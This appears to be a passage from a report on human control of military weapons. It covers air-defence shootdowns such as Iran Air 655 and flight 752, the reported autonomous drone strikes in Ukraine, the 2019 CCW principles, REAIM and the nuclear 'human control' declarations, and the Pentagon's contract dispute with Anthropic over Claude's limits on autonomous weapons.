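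The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put Rogers's decision time at less than five minutes in his review, which is included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). Rogers also had reason to fear waiting. Bode and Watts (2021) recall in *Meaning-less Human Control* that, a year earlier, the captain of another American warship had held fire against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 sailors.

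The crew first mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Aircraft answer radio queries with identification codes, and an operator picked up a code that only military aircraft use. The code probably came from another plane at the airport, because the operator had pointed the equipment there and it did not follow the airliner automatically. Samuel Cox (2018) adds in *The Fog of War*, a history for the US Navy, that a sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight. The room was dark, the plane was late, and Dubai was in a different time zone.

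Then a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The investigators could not explain the error, but Cox traces it to a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis had first labelled the airliner 4474. It later switched to 4131, the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using for the same plane, and gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got correctly described the jet, not the airliner.

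The Sides was a less advanced ship, but its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. It was climbing steadily, gave off none of an F-14's electronic signals, and did not react when Carlson pointed a missile radar at it. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Rogers had better information from Aegis.

Crowe doubted that the crew's mistakes mattered much. Even if they had not labelled the aircraft an F-14, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield, heading for his ship and ignoring its warnings. This is a reasonable defence of what Rogers did in the last few minutes, although Carlson had much the same data and did not fire. It does less to justify Rogers's earlier decision to enter Iranian waters, against standing orders, after his helicopter reported coming under fire. Some other captains thought that his aggression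 had caused the crisis.

Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes. The defence secretary withdrew the one censure a senior commander had issued. No officer or sailor would be disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Rogers, who had given the order to fire, received a medal at the end of his tour. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents.

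### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three crew members in total. Unlike Aegis, the Patriot system itself misidentified the Tornado. Its software sorts objects on the radar into aircraft and types of missile, mainly by how they fly, and it classified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery also sent the jet an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply.

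The crew then had about a minute to decide, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision. Bode and Watts quote the British Ministry of Defence's finding that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

Even a more sceptical officer would have had little information to judge by. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly in many exercises, and a Pentagon task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The crews knew hardly any of this. The army had also reduced their training and experience because it was so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode.

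*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Even a diligent supervisor may defer, because overruling a system that is usually right takes evidence the supervisor may not have. But a system that is right nearly all the time can still often be wrong when it recommends firing.

The Patriots' record shows how. They engaged 11 targets during the invasion, and two of those, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Suppose that 10,000 friendly flights had passed within range of their radars. The error rate per flight would then be only

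2 / 10,000 = 0.02%.

The crews would have seen almost no mistakes and would have had every reason to trust the system. Yet nearly one in five engagements would have been wrong, because enemy missiles were so much rarer than friendly planes. The figure of 10,000 is invented, but any large number gives the same result. Likewise, the drones in the launch example make more wrong strikes when there are more civilian vehicles for every armoured one.

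It is unclear how much the crews were deciding. Some experts say the Patriot's automatic mode needs a person to make the final launch decision, while others say it can fire by itself once the crew has set it to "ready". Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before such missile defences use lethal force. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, observed that a "warm body" at the controls is enough to satisfy this requirement. Critics of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons worry that its "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be satisfied in the same way.

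After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing. That protected friendly pilots, but Hawley said it "took Patriot out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. The British inquiry attributed the loss of the Tornado to several factors, including the software's criteria, the crew's training, and the jet's own friend-or-foe equipment. Bode and Watts describe new rules and slightly longer training as consequences, but no penalties for anyone.

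### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just left Tehran, and killed all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected retaliation. The unit had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to Iranian commanders, the operator mistook the airliner for one of these and tried to get permission to fire, but could not get through. They said the operator had about ten seconds to decide, which is as long as the operator in the launch example has to cancel a strike.

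A Tor in automatic mode targets anything it does not recognise as friendly. But Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating it manually, because the software would not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile, which flies very differently. If so, the error was mainly human.

Iran's civil aviation authority explained in its final report of March 2021 that the crew had moved the air defence unit and failed to realign it, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from a different direction. The operator fired without the required approval, then fired again roughly half a minute later.

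If this is right, the ten seconds mattered less than they seem to, because an operator who studied the display for five minutes would have seen the same false direction. A call to air traffic control would have identified the plane, but the unit had no link to the civilian radar picture. Even so, the operator could have noticed that the speed and altitude were those of an airliner. The requirement to get approval was meant for this situation. A rule to hold fire when communications fail would have saved the plane, but it would also have let a real cruise missile through.

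Canada lost many citizens and residents in the shootdown. Its government's investigators found no evidence that Iran had planned it, but they blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for, among other things, leaving the airspace open on a night when Iran expected to be attacked. The authorities had hours, rather than seconds, to make that decision.

In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison, and nine others to between one and three years. An association of victims' families rejected the proceedings and wanted higher-ranking officials to stand trial. In July 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice. The court decides disputes between states, so it can order a government to pay compensation but cannot convict anyone.

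### A study of 28 air defence systems

Bode and Watts looked at whether such failures were exceptional or typical of the way people work with these weapons. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used, and traced how upgrades had automated them over time. Eleven of the systems defend ships or bases at short range, eleven defend larger areas, and six intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts also recorded how fast each system can respond and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough measures of how much room is left for human decisions. Many of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

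They combined the catalogue with case studies of the shootdowns of flights 655 and 752, the two jets in Iraq, and Malaysia Airlines flight 17. A Buk missile destroyed flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher came from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists, probably without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it.

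Bode and Watts found that crews had gradually moved from operating these weapons to monitoring them. Monitoring can be harder, because crews have only seconds to question a process they no longer carry out themselves. They conclude that control has become "meaningless" in some situations, even where a person formally makes the final decision. They also argue, as Bode did again in 2025, that such practice is becoming the standard.

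In each case, the people deciding had too little time, and they also lacked a fact that another person or system had.

| Shootdown | Time to decide | What the crew did not know | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Under five minutes | The aircraft was climbing | On their own ship's system and aboard USS Sides |
| British Tornado | About one minute | The software and friend-or-foe equipment were unreliable | In army test and exercise results |
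| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Unknown | The aircraft was an airliner | With air traffic control |
| Ukraine International 752 | About ten seconds | The aircraft had just left Tehran's airport | With air traffic control |

A rule that gave operators more time would have helped the crew of the Vincennes only if someone had used the time to recheck the aircraft's altitude. It might not have prevented the shootdown of the Tornado. This supports the view that operators need to understand both the weapon and the situation around it, and have a way to abort.

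Bode and Watts acknowledge several of the study's limits. They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and armed forces rarely publish failed tests or their rules of engagement. A system may have an automatic mode that its owners seldom use. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous in these sources, since it sometimes means only that a battery can work without links to other units. They therefore call their entries indicative rather than definite.

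A further weakness is that the case studies cover only incidents that ended in disaster. Nobody has counted how often a supervisor noticed a mistake and held fire, so the study cannot show how often supervision works. The response times are also the systems' fastest, and the Patriot crew had about ten times as long as the quickest systems take. The evidence refutes the idea that a person at the controls guarantees control, but it does not show that the person is usually useless.

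### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when a highly automated system has an accident, the nearest human may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

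Some reactions to these shootdowns fit the idea. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings in 1988 that the investigation blamed the sailors on the Vincennes and not Aegis. Crowe agreed that the system had "performed as designed", but he also recommended changing its displays, including adding a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Performing as designed is a weak defence if the design leaves out something that a crew under attack urgently needs. In Iran, a general attributed the loss of flight 752 to a mistake by "one of our members", and the unit commander later received by far the longest sentence.

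However, the sailors on the Vincennes were blamed but not punished, and the inquiry into the Tornado shootdown spread the blame widely. The commander in Tehran is also an imperfect example, because firing without permission was itself a fault. Elish's idea describes a risk more than a regular pattern.

People who did not fire the weapon can also be held responsible. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the people on flight 17 because they had helped to obtain and deploy the Buk. The court did not establish who had launched the missile. It thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but this was no defence, because the defendants had no right under the law of war to attack military aircraft either. Soldiers in a state's regular forces do have that right, so a prosecutor could not use the same argument against a Patriot crew.

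### The reported test near Bakhmut

The Center for War Studies' *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* summarises a later study in which Bode and Watts examined 24 loitering munitions, drones that circle an area, search for a target and dive on it. A person authorised strikes by most of these drones, though some manufacturers hinted that theirs could attack without that authorisation. The same page mentions a 2021 UN panel report, which suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya may have been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

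A stronger claim appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker whom the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes as a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 with a "Terminator Mode" switched on. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area, and their operators concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

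Some writers, such as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, state as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants. Others are rightly more cautious. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, attributes the claim to an arms manufacturer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and adds "if confirmed".

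It is well established that Kokhanovskyy made the claim, and drones like these are technically plausible. The deaths are less certain, because people inferred them afterwards from the scene. On an active front, an artillery shell or a piloted drone could have killed the soldiers. With ten drones and only three known targets, it is also unclear what most of the drones hit, or whether several hit the same truck. A company that sells drones also benefits from a reputation for making them deadly.

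If the account is accurate, the test closely resembles the launch example, except that the commander in the example restricted the drones to armoured vehicles, while the reported test let them attack anything in the chosen area. An operator could know beforehand where the area was and perhaps who had been there recently, but had no chance after launch to spare a medic or a surrendering soldier. The test may still have been lawful if the drones attacked only soldiers who were fighting, and then there would be no crime, however little control the operator had.

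### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48 (CNN Brasil, *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia*, 2026). Ukrainian investigators concluded that artificial intelligence had been steering the drone.

News outlets in several countries carried the story, but they all repeated a single New York Times report of 24 August, so they do not confirm one another. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukraine's investigators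 believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator. This physical evidence is considerably better than a manufacturer's account, but it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and finding the software does not by itself prove what the software was doing in the last few seconds before the strike.

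The drone hit a wall before it reached its target, and the blast and fragments killed three people nearby. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station. So people had chosen the kind of object to attack, and apparently the place, and the software failed to fly the drone over a building. A pilot with a video link might have avoided the wall and hit the tanks, which were in the middle of a city. The headlines nonetheless suggest that a machine decided to kill the three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), for example, describes the drone as fully autonomous.

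The drone may not count as an autonomous weapon, even if AI guided it without a human operator. It was autonomous if the software looked for anything resembling a propane tank and picked one. If its operators had already picked out particular tanks and the software only guided the drone to them, it was closer to a missile that steers itself onto a chosen target, which the usual definition excludes.

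Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the strike illustrates the responsibility gap, because the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". He adds that when jamming cuts the link, nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted. That is too strong as a general claim, since the software in Zaporizhzhia survived well enough for investigators to read. They could learn even more from a video recording stored on the drone, if the recording survived the explosion.

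His argument is more convincing about the crash than about the choice of target. If the station had no military use, the people who chose it deliberately attacked a civilian object, and the drone's autonomy does not excuse them. If it supplied military vehicles, it may have been a lawful target. A prosecutor would then have to examine the operators' decision to send into a city an experimental drone that they could not call off, and prove the knowledge or intent the charge required. The outcome would depend on what the operators knew about earlier crashes.

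Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these systems to be liable. In this case that would require distinguishing between the suppliers. Nvidia's module is commercially available and has many civilian uses, so Nvidia has little control over where it ends up. Whoever trained the software to recognise propane tanks had a much clearer idea of what it was for.

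## The 2019 guiding principles and the political declarations that followed

In November 2019, after more than five years of talks, CCW member states endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One of them requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but none requires a human to be able to shape or stop what a weapon does. Most of the political declarations that governments have made since then also affirm human responsibility without requiring this kind of control, except where they deal with nuclear weapons.

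### Why states could agree on responsibility

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises how the experts' group reached the principles in stages. In 2017 the experts agreed that states remain responsible for deploying new weapons, and that the "human element" needed further thought. In 2018 they drafted a list of possible principles, including the one on human responsibility. In 2019 they added a principle on how people and machines interact. They also concluded that human judgement is essential to lawful use, but did not make that a principle. They left the type and degree of human involvement for later.

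States readily accepted the principle of human responsibility because it changed very little. They were already liable for wrongful acts by their armed forces, and no government wanted to argue that a machine should be held responsible instead. Richard Moyes's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for Article 36, notes that no state had denied that humanitarian law applied to these weapons either. It says such assertions could become a "comfortable mantra" for governments relieved to have something incontestable to put in their statements.

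Control was harder to agree on, partly because of its link to a proposed political declaration. The declaration was one of four options the experts had discussed in 2018, along with a treaty, further discussion, and no new legal measures. It would have included the necessity of human control, so a government that wanted no new commitments had reason to avoid the word. States adopted the principles without prejudice to any of these options (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*) and reached no consensus on which to pursue.

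Requiring control would also have cost states money and limited their freedom of action. The ICRC (2019) said at the talks that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical controls to do so. A state that accepted this would have had to fit radio links to its drones or explain why it hadn't. In any case, the United States preferred "judgment" to "control".

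According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia called human control an important constraint in December 2024, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The law does lack clear definitions of these phrases, which helps explain why responsibility was easier to agree on, since lawyers had been defining it for decades. This is a weak reason never to include the phrases, because states can define a new term in the agreement that introduces it, but under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to keep a term out.

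The chair of the 2020 talks suggested that states might agree to ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, but the CCW Group of Governmental Experts could not agree on a substantive report. In the group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), states recognised their responsibility for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons and added that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. In 2023 they also agreed that states should limit the weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations. SIPRI and the ICRC had recommended similar limits as a way of keeping human control, so states had accepted some of the substance of control without using the term.

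### What the principles require and leave open

Three of the eleven principles in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) deal directly with the role of people. The other eight are more general. Under them, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and states must review the legality of new weapons. States should consider security against hackers and terrorists, assess and reduce risks, and consider how the technology might help them comply with the law. They should also avoid describing the weapons as if they were people, and avoid hampering peaceful technology. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

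The principle on responsibility is that "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", on the grounds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This usefully prevents a government from blaming the software, but it does not specify who is responsible, or what that person must have known or been able to do. It is also unclear what counts as a decision. If a drone's selection of a particular vehicle counts, some human must answer for a decision that no human made, whereas the principle covers much less if only the launch counts.

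States should consider responsibility "across the entire life cycle" of the weapon. This could extend responsibility to the engineers who chose the software's training examples and the officials who approved it. It could also spread responsibility thinly. Moyes feared that armed forces would distribute it through their bureaucracies until no one was really responsible.

The principle on human-machine interaction comes closest to calling for human control. The interaction "should ensure" that any use of the weapon is lawful, and states should take into account the operational context and what the weapon can do. But the interaction may take "various forms" and occur at "various stages of the life cycle", so programming a target profile in a factory counts. Moyes thought the mention of operational context implied that some of the interaction should happen when people know where they will use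 the weapon, but he noted that a state could interpret "context" as broadly as "at sea". Bode counts this principle among the signs of an emerging norm of human control, but accepts that the required quality of control is unclear.

The third principle requires accountability, including by operating weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The word "control" appears nowhere else in the eleven principles. "Command and control" is the ordinary military term for how commanders direct their forces, and a weapon can be within the chain of command even if nobody can recall it, as long as someone with authority ordered its use.

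Moyes saw some value in this principle because it treats gaps in accountability as failures of management rather than an inevitable result of the technology. He worried about a commander who is accountable under the chain of command but "not reasonably responsible" for the outcome, because the institution authorised a weapon with too much freedom. He uses "responsible" here to mean fairly to blame, and the principle does not ensure that the person held accountable is the one who deserves the blame.

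### The Political Declaration and its two versions

France, Germany and their partners in a group called the Alliance for Multilateralism soon reissued the eleven principles as a political declaration. The United States issued its own declaration, the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), on 16 February 2023. It covered all military AI, including payroll software as well as weapons. Months later, no other state had publicly endorsed it, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), which quotes a campaigner calling it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

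American diplomats then negotiated a second version with other governments. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. The number rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*) and exceeded 50 by March 2024 (Depp 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*). China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia had not joined by then, and neither had two American allies, Norway and the Philippines.

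The February version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Gizmodo, *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*). The negotiators removed this Pentagon phrase from the November version, which asks states to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care" and that people who use or approve military AI have enough training to make "context-informed judgments". Read literally, the second provision is a duty to train people, but Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, interpret it as meaning that personnel *must* make such judgments. Steene helped develop the declaration, so this is probably what the Americans intended, though other endorsers need not agree.

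Some changes made the text stricter by adding a warning about automation bias and a requirement that designs and data be transparent to a country's own defence staff as well as auditable by them. Another change loosened it. States are now to implement the measures "at relevant stages" rather than apply them "across the life cycle" of a system, so each government can decide which stages are relevant.

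The word "control" appears in the November version only as part of "command and control". The closest provision to a power to stop a weapon is a clause on safeguards, which gives "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" as an example. Steene and Jenks's example of a safeguard is a space rocket that monitors itself and self-destructs faster than a person could react. So a state can follow this clause without giving anyone the means to stop the weapon.

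### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the United States announced its declaration. The summits' outcome documents are not legally binding either.

| Text | Wording on the role of people | Endorsing states | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, *Call to Action*, February 2023 | "human oversight of the use of AI systems" | 57 | Brazil, India, Israel, South Africa; Russia was not invited |
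| US-led declaration, February 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment"; "human control" for nuclear weapons | None announced | All other states |
| US-led declaration, November 2023 | "appropriate care"; "context-informed judgments" | More than 50 by March 2024 | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia |
| Seoul, *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | "human control and involvement" for nuclear weapons | More than 60 | China, India, Russia |
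| A Coruña, *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | States and individuals "remain accountable"; AI should "support, not replace" human judgement | 45 by July 2026 | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States |

The word chosen in The Hague, "oversight", is weaker than "control" because a person can oversee a process without being able to change it. The Seoul document went further. Besides its sentence on nuclear weapons, it called for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force, but it did not specify those measures.

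At the A Coruña summit, Spain's government promoted a stronger position than the final document adopted. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the endorsers, and in its account of the summit the ministry describes preserving "human responsibility and control at all times". REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the document they endorsed, mentions loss of control as a risk and calls for clear chains of command and control, but does not call for human control over a weapon. It calls for "appropriate" human involvement that takes into account factors such as the operator's training and fatigue.

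The document's provisions on responsibility are more inventive. People remain accountable for omissions as well as actions, which matters for an operator who could have cancelled a strike but didn't. States should also keep audit trails, and consider digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. These measures would make it easier to find out who did what.

Support was lower than before. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements from the 85 states attending and noted that this was the first of the three documents that neither China nor the United States endorsed. RSIS blames a long delay and worsening relations among the major powers. A stricter text is unlikely to be the reason, since this one dropped the nuclear sentence that the United States had accepted in Seoul. Poland and the three Baltic states,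 which have endorsed other texts on military AI, are also missing from the Spanish list.

### "Human control" over nuclear launch

Governments that avoid the word "control" for drones have used it repeatedly for nuclear weapons. At a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, as quoted in SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025).

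The United States put nearly the same sentence about human control of nuclear weapons into its declaration of February 2023, but changed "we will" to "States should", as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* shows. The change turned a promise by three countries into a norm for all states. By November, the sentence was no longer in the declaration. Depp explains that many of the states joining the declaration did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing on how to constrain them. Non-nuclear states cannot all hold this objection, because more than 60 states accepted the sentence in Seoul ten months later. Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign.

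China did accept a shorter version two months later, in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This version covers only the decision, while the 2022 commitment also covers the actions that inform it, such as detecting an attack, and those that carry it out.

The difference matters because the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers all see value in AI for early warning and decision support, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024). Suppose a real nuclear attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, and an AI warning system wrongly reports an attack one day in 100,000. Over a million days there would be about ten false alarms for every real one, so when the system raised the alarm, the chance that the attack was real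 would be only

1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%.

A president who trusted the system could keep full control over the decision and still start a war by mistake, much as the Patriot crews fired on friendly jets. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* therefore recommends that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

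The same governments were much less willing to support a text on the subject in the General Assembly. On 6 November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, according to RSIS (2026), and every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

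These votes do not show that the nuclear powers had abandoned human control. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees safety from them, which is reason enough for a nuclear power not to support it. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both to inform the president's decisions and to execute them. RSIS explains the votes by saying that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone else to impose conditions on their arsenals. They are willing to promise human control in their own words. Russia, for example, told the 2026 treaty conference that human "involvement and judgment" play a decisive role.

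On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Why the stronger word was acceptable there

The promise requires little change from the nuclear powers. Presidents and prime ministers already reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and the three Western powers described their 2022 commitment as consistent with long-standing policy. The decision is also extremely rare, and requiring a human to make it affects only a handful of people. By contrast, a rule requiring human control of every drone strike would affect thousands of soldiers a day, many of them facing an enemy who jams their radios.

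Each nuclear power also has a strong interest in the others keeping the promise. If one side automated its launches, a software fault could destroy the other side's cities. A faulty drone can kill an ambulance crew, but that risk does not frighten rival governments into restraint.

"Control" is also a weaker requirement in the nuclear texts than it sounds. "Human control over the decision" means that a person decides whether to launch. It cannot include stopping the weapon afterwards, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. This is closer to what the United States calls "judgment", so much of the apparent gap between the nuclear and the conventional texts is a difference in vocabulary. The 2022 wording is an exception, because control over everything critical to informing a decision would be a real restriction.

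Even that wording is imprecise. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement on keeping human control, but says states have not clearly defined which actions that control covers. War on the Rocks points out that there is also no simple way to verify the promises. An inspector could count missiles, but would find it much harder to determine how much an officer relies on a warning system. Governments can accept strong wording more easily when compliance is hard to check.

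### The ten drones under the 2019 principles

The launch of ten drones satisfies the principle on responsibility, because the commander and the state are both accountable for it and nobody has blamed the software for what happened to the ambulance. It also satisfies the principle on the chain of command if the commander had the authority to launch.

The principle on human-machine interaction is harder to apply. The limits that the commander set before launch all count as interaction, but the interaction should ensure that the attack is lawful. If a radio link was feasible and the duty to take precautions therefore required one, the interaction was inadequate. The principle does not require a link if the law did not. Lawyers would have to find the answer in the rules on attack, and the principle would add only that they should consider the context, such as the civilian traffic.

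Suppose the army had approved the drones for any half-hour mission without telling the commander that the drones mistakenly attack 1% of the civilian vehicles they meet. The commander would still be accountable for the ambulance, although much of the fault would lie with whoever withheld the figure. This situation worried Moyes, and the launch would still comply with the principle on the chain of command. The call for risk assessments helps a little, because someone should have calculated the 40% chance of a wrong strike and tried to reduce it. However, the principles set no limit on the risk a commander may accept.

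The lack of a radio link means nobody can save the ambulance, but it could also count in the drones' favour. States should consider safeguards against hacking, and a drone that receives no signals is harder to hack, though an enemy could still try to fool its sensors.

If states applied the sentences about nuclear weapons to drones, it would be clearer whether this launch is acceptable. Under Biden and Xi's wording, it would be, because a human controlled the decision to use the drones. Under the 2022 wording, humans would have to maintain control and involvement in every action critical to informing and executing the attack. The launch would not meet that requirement, because recognising a vehicle as a target is such an action and only the drones do it.

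## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke with the AI company Anthropic over two limits on military use of Anthropic's model. One ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, its rival OpenAI announced a contract that it said protected the same limits. The exact wording of a contract matters more than the wording of a political declaration because a court can enforce a contract. OpenAI's chief executive spoke of "human responsibility" and the company promised a ban, but the clause it published applies only where another rule "requires human control".

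### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These terms were in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

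That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. In both cases the company doubted that a use should be allowed just because it was legal.

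Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier setting the test at all. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits. But if the supplier decides whether to grant exceptions, Hegseth's complaint has some basis.

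Some critics of the Pentagon also worry about this. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

The Pentagon and Anthropic were not obviously far apart on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's public assurance did not rule out the weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Involvement" is a very low standard, because the commander who launches ten drones without a radio link is involved.

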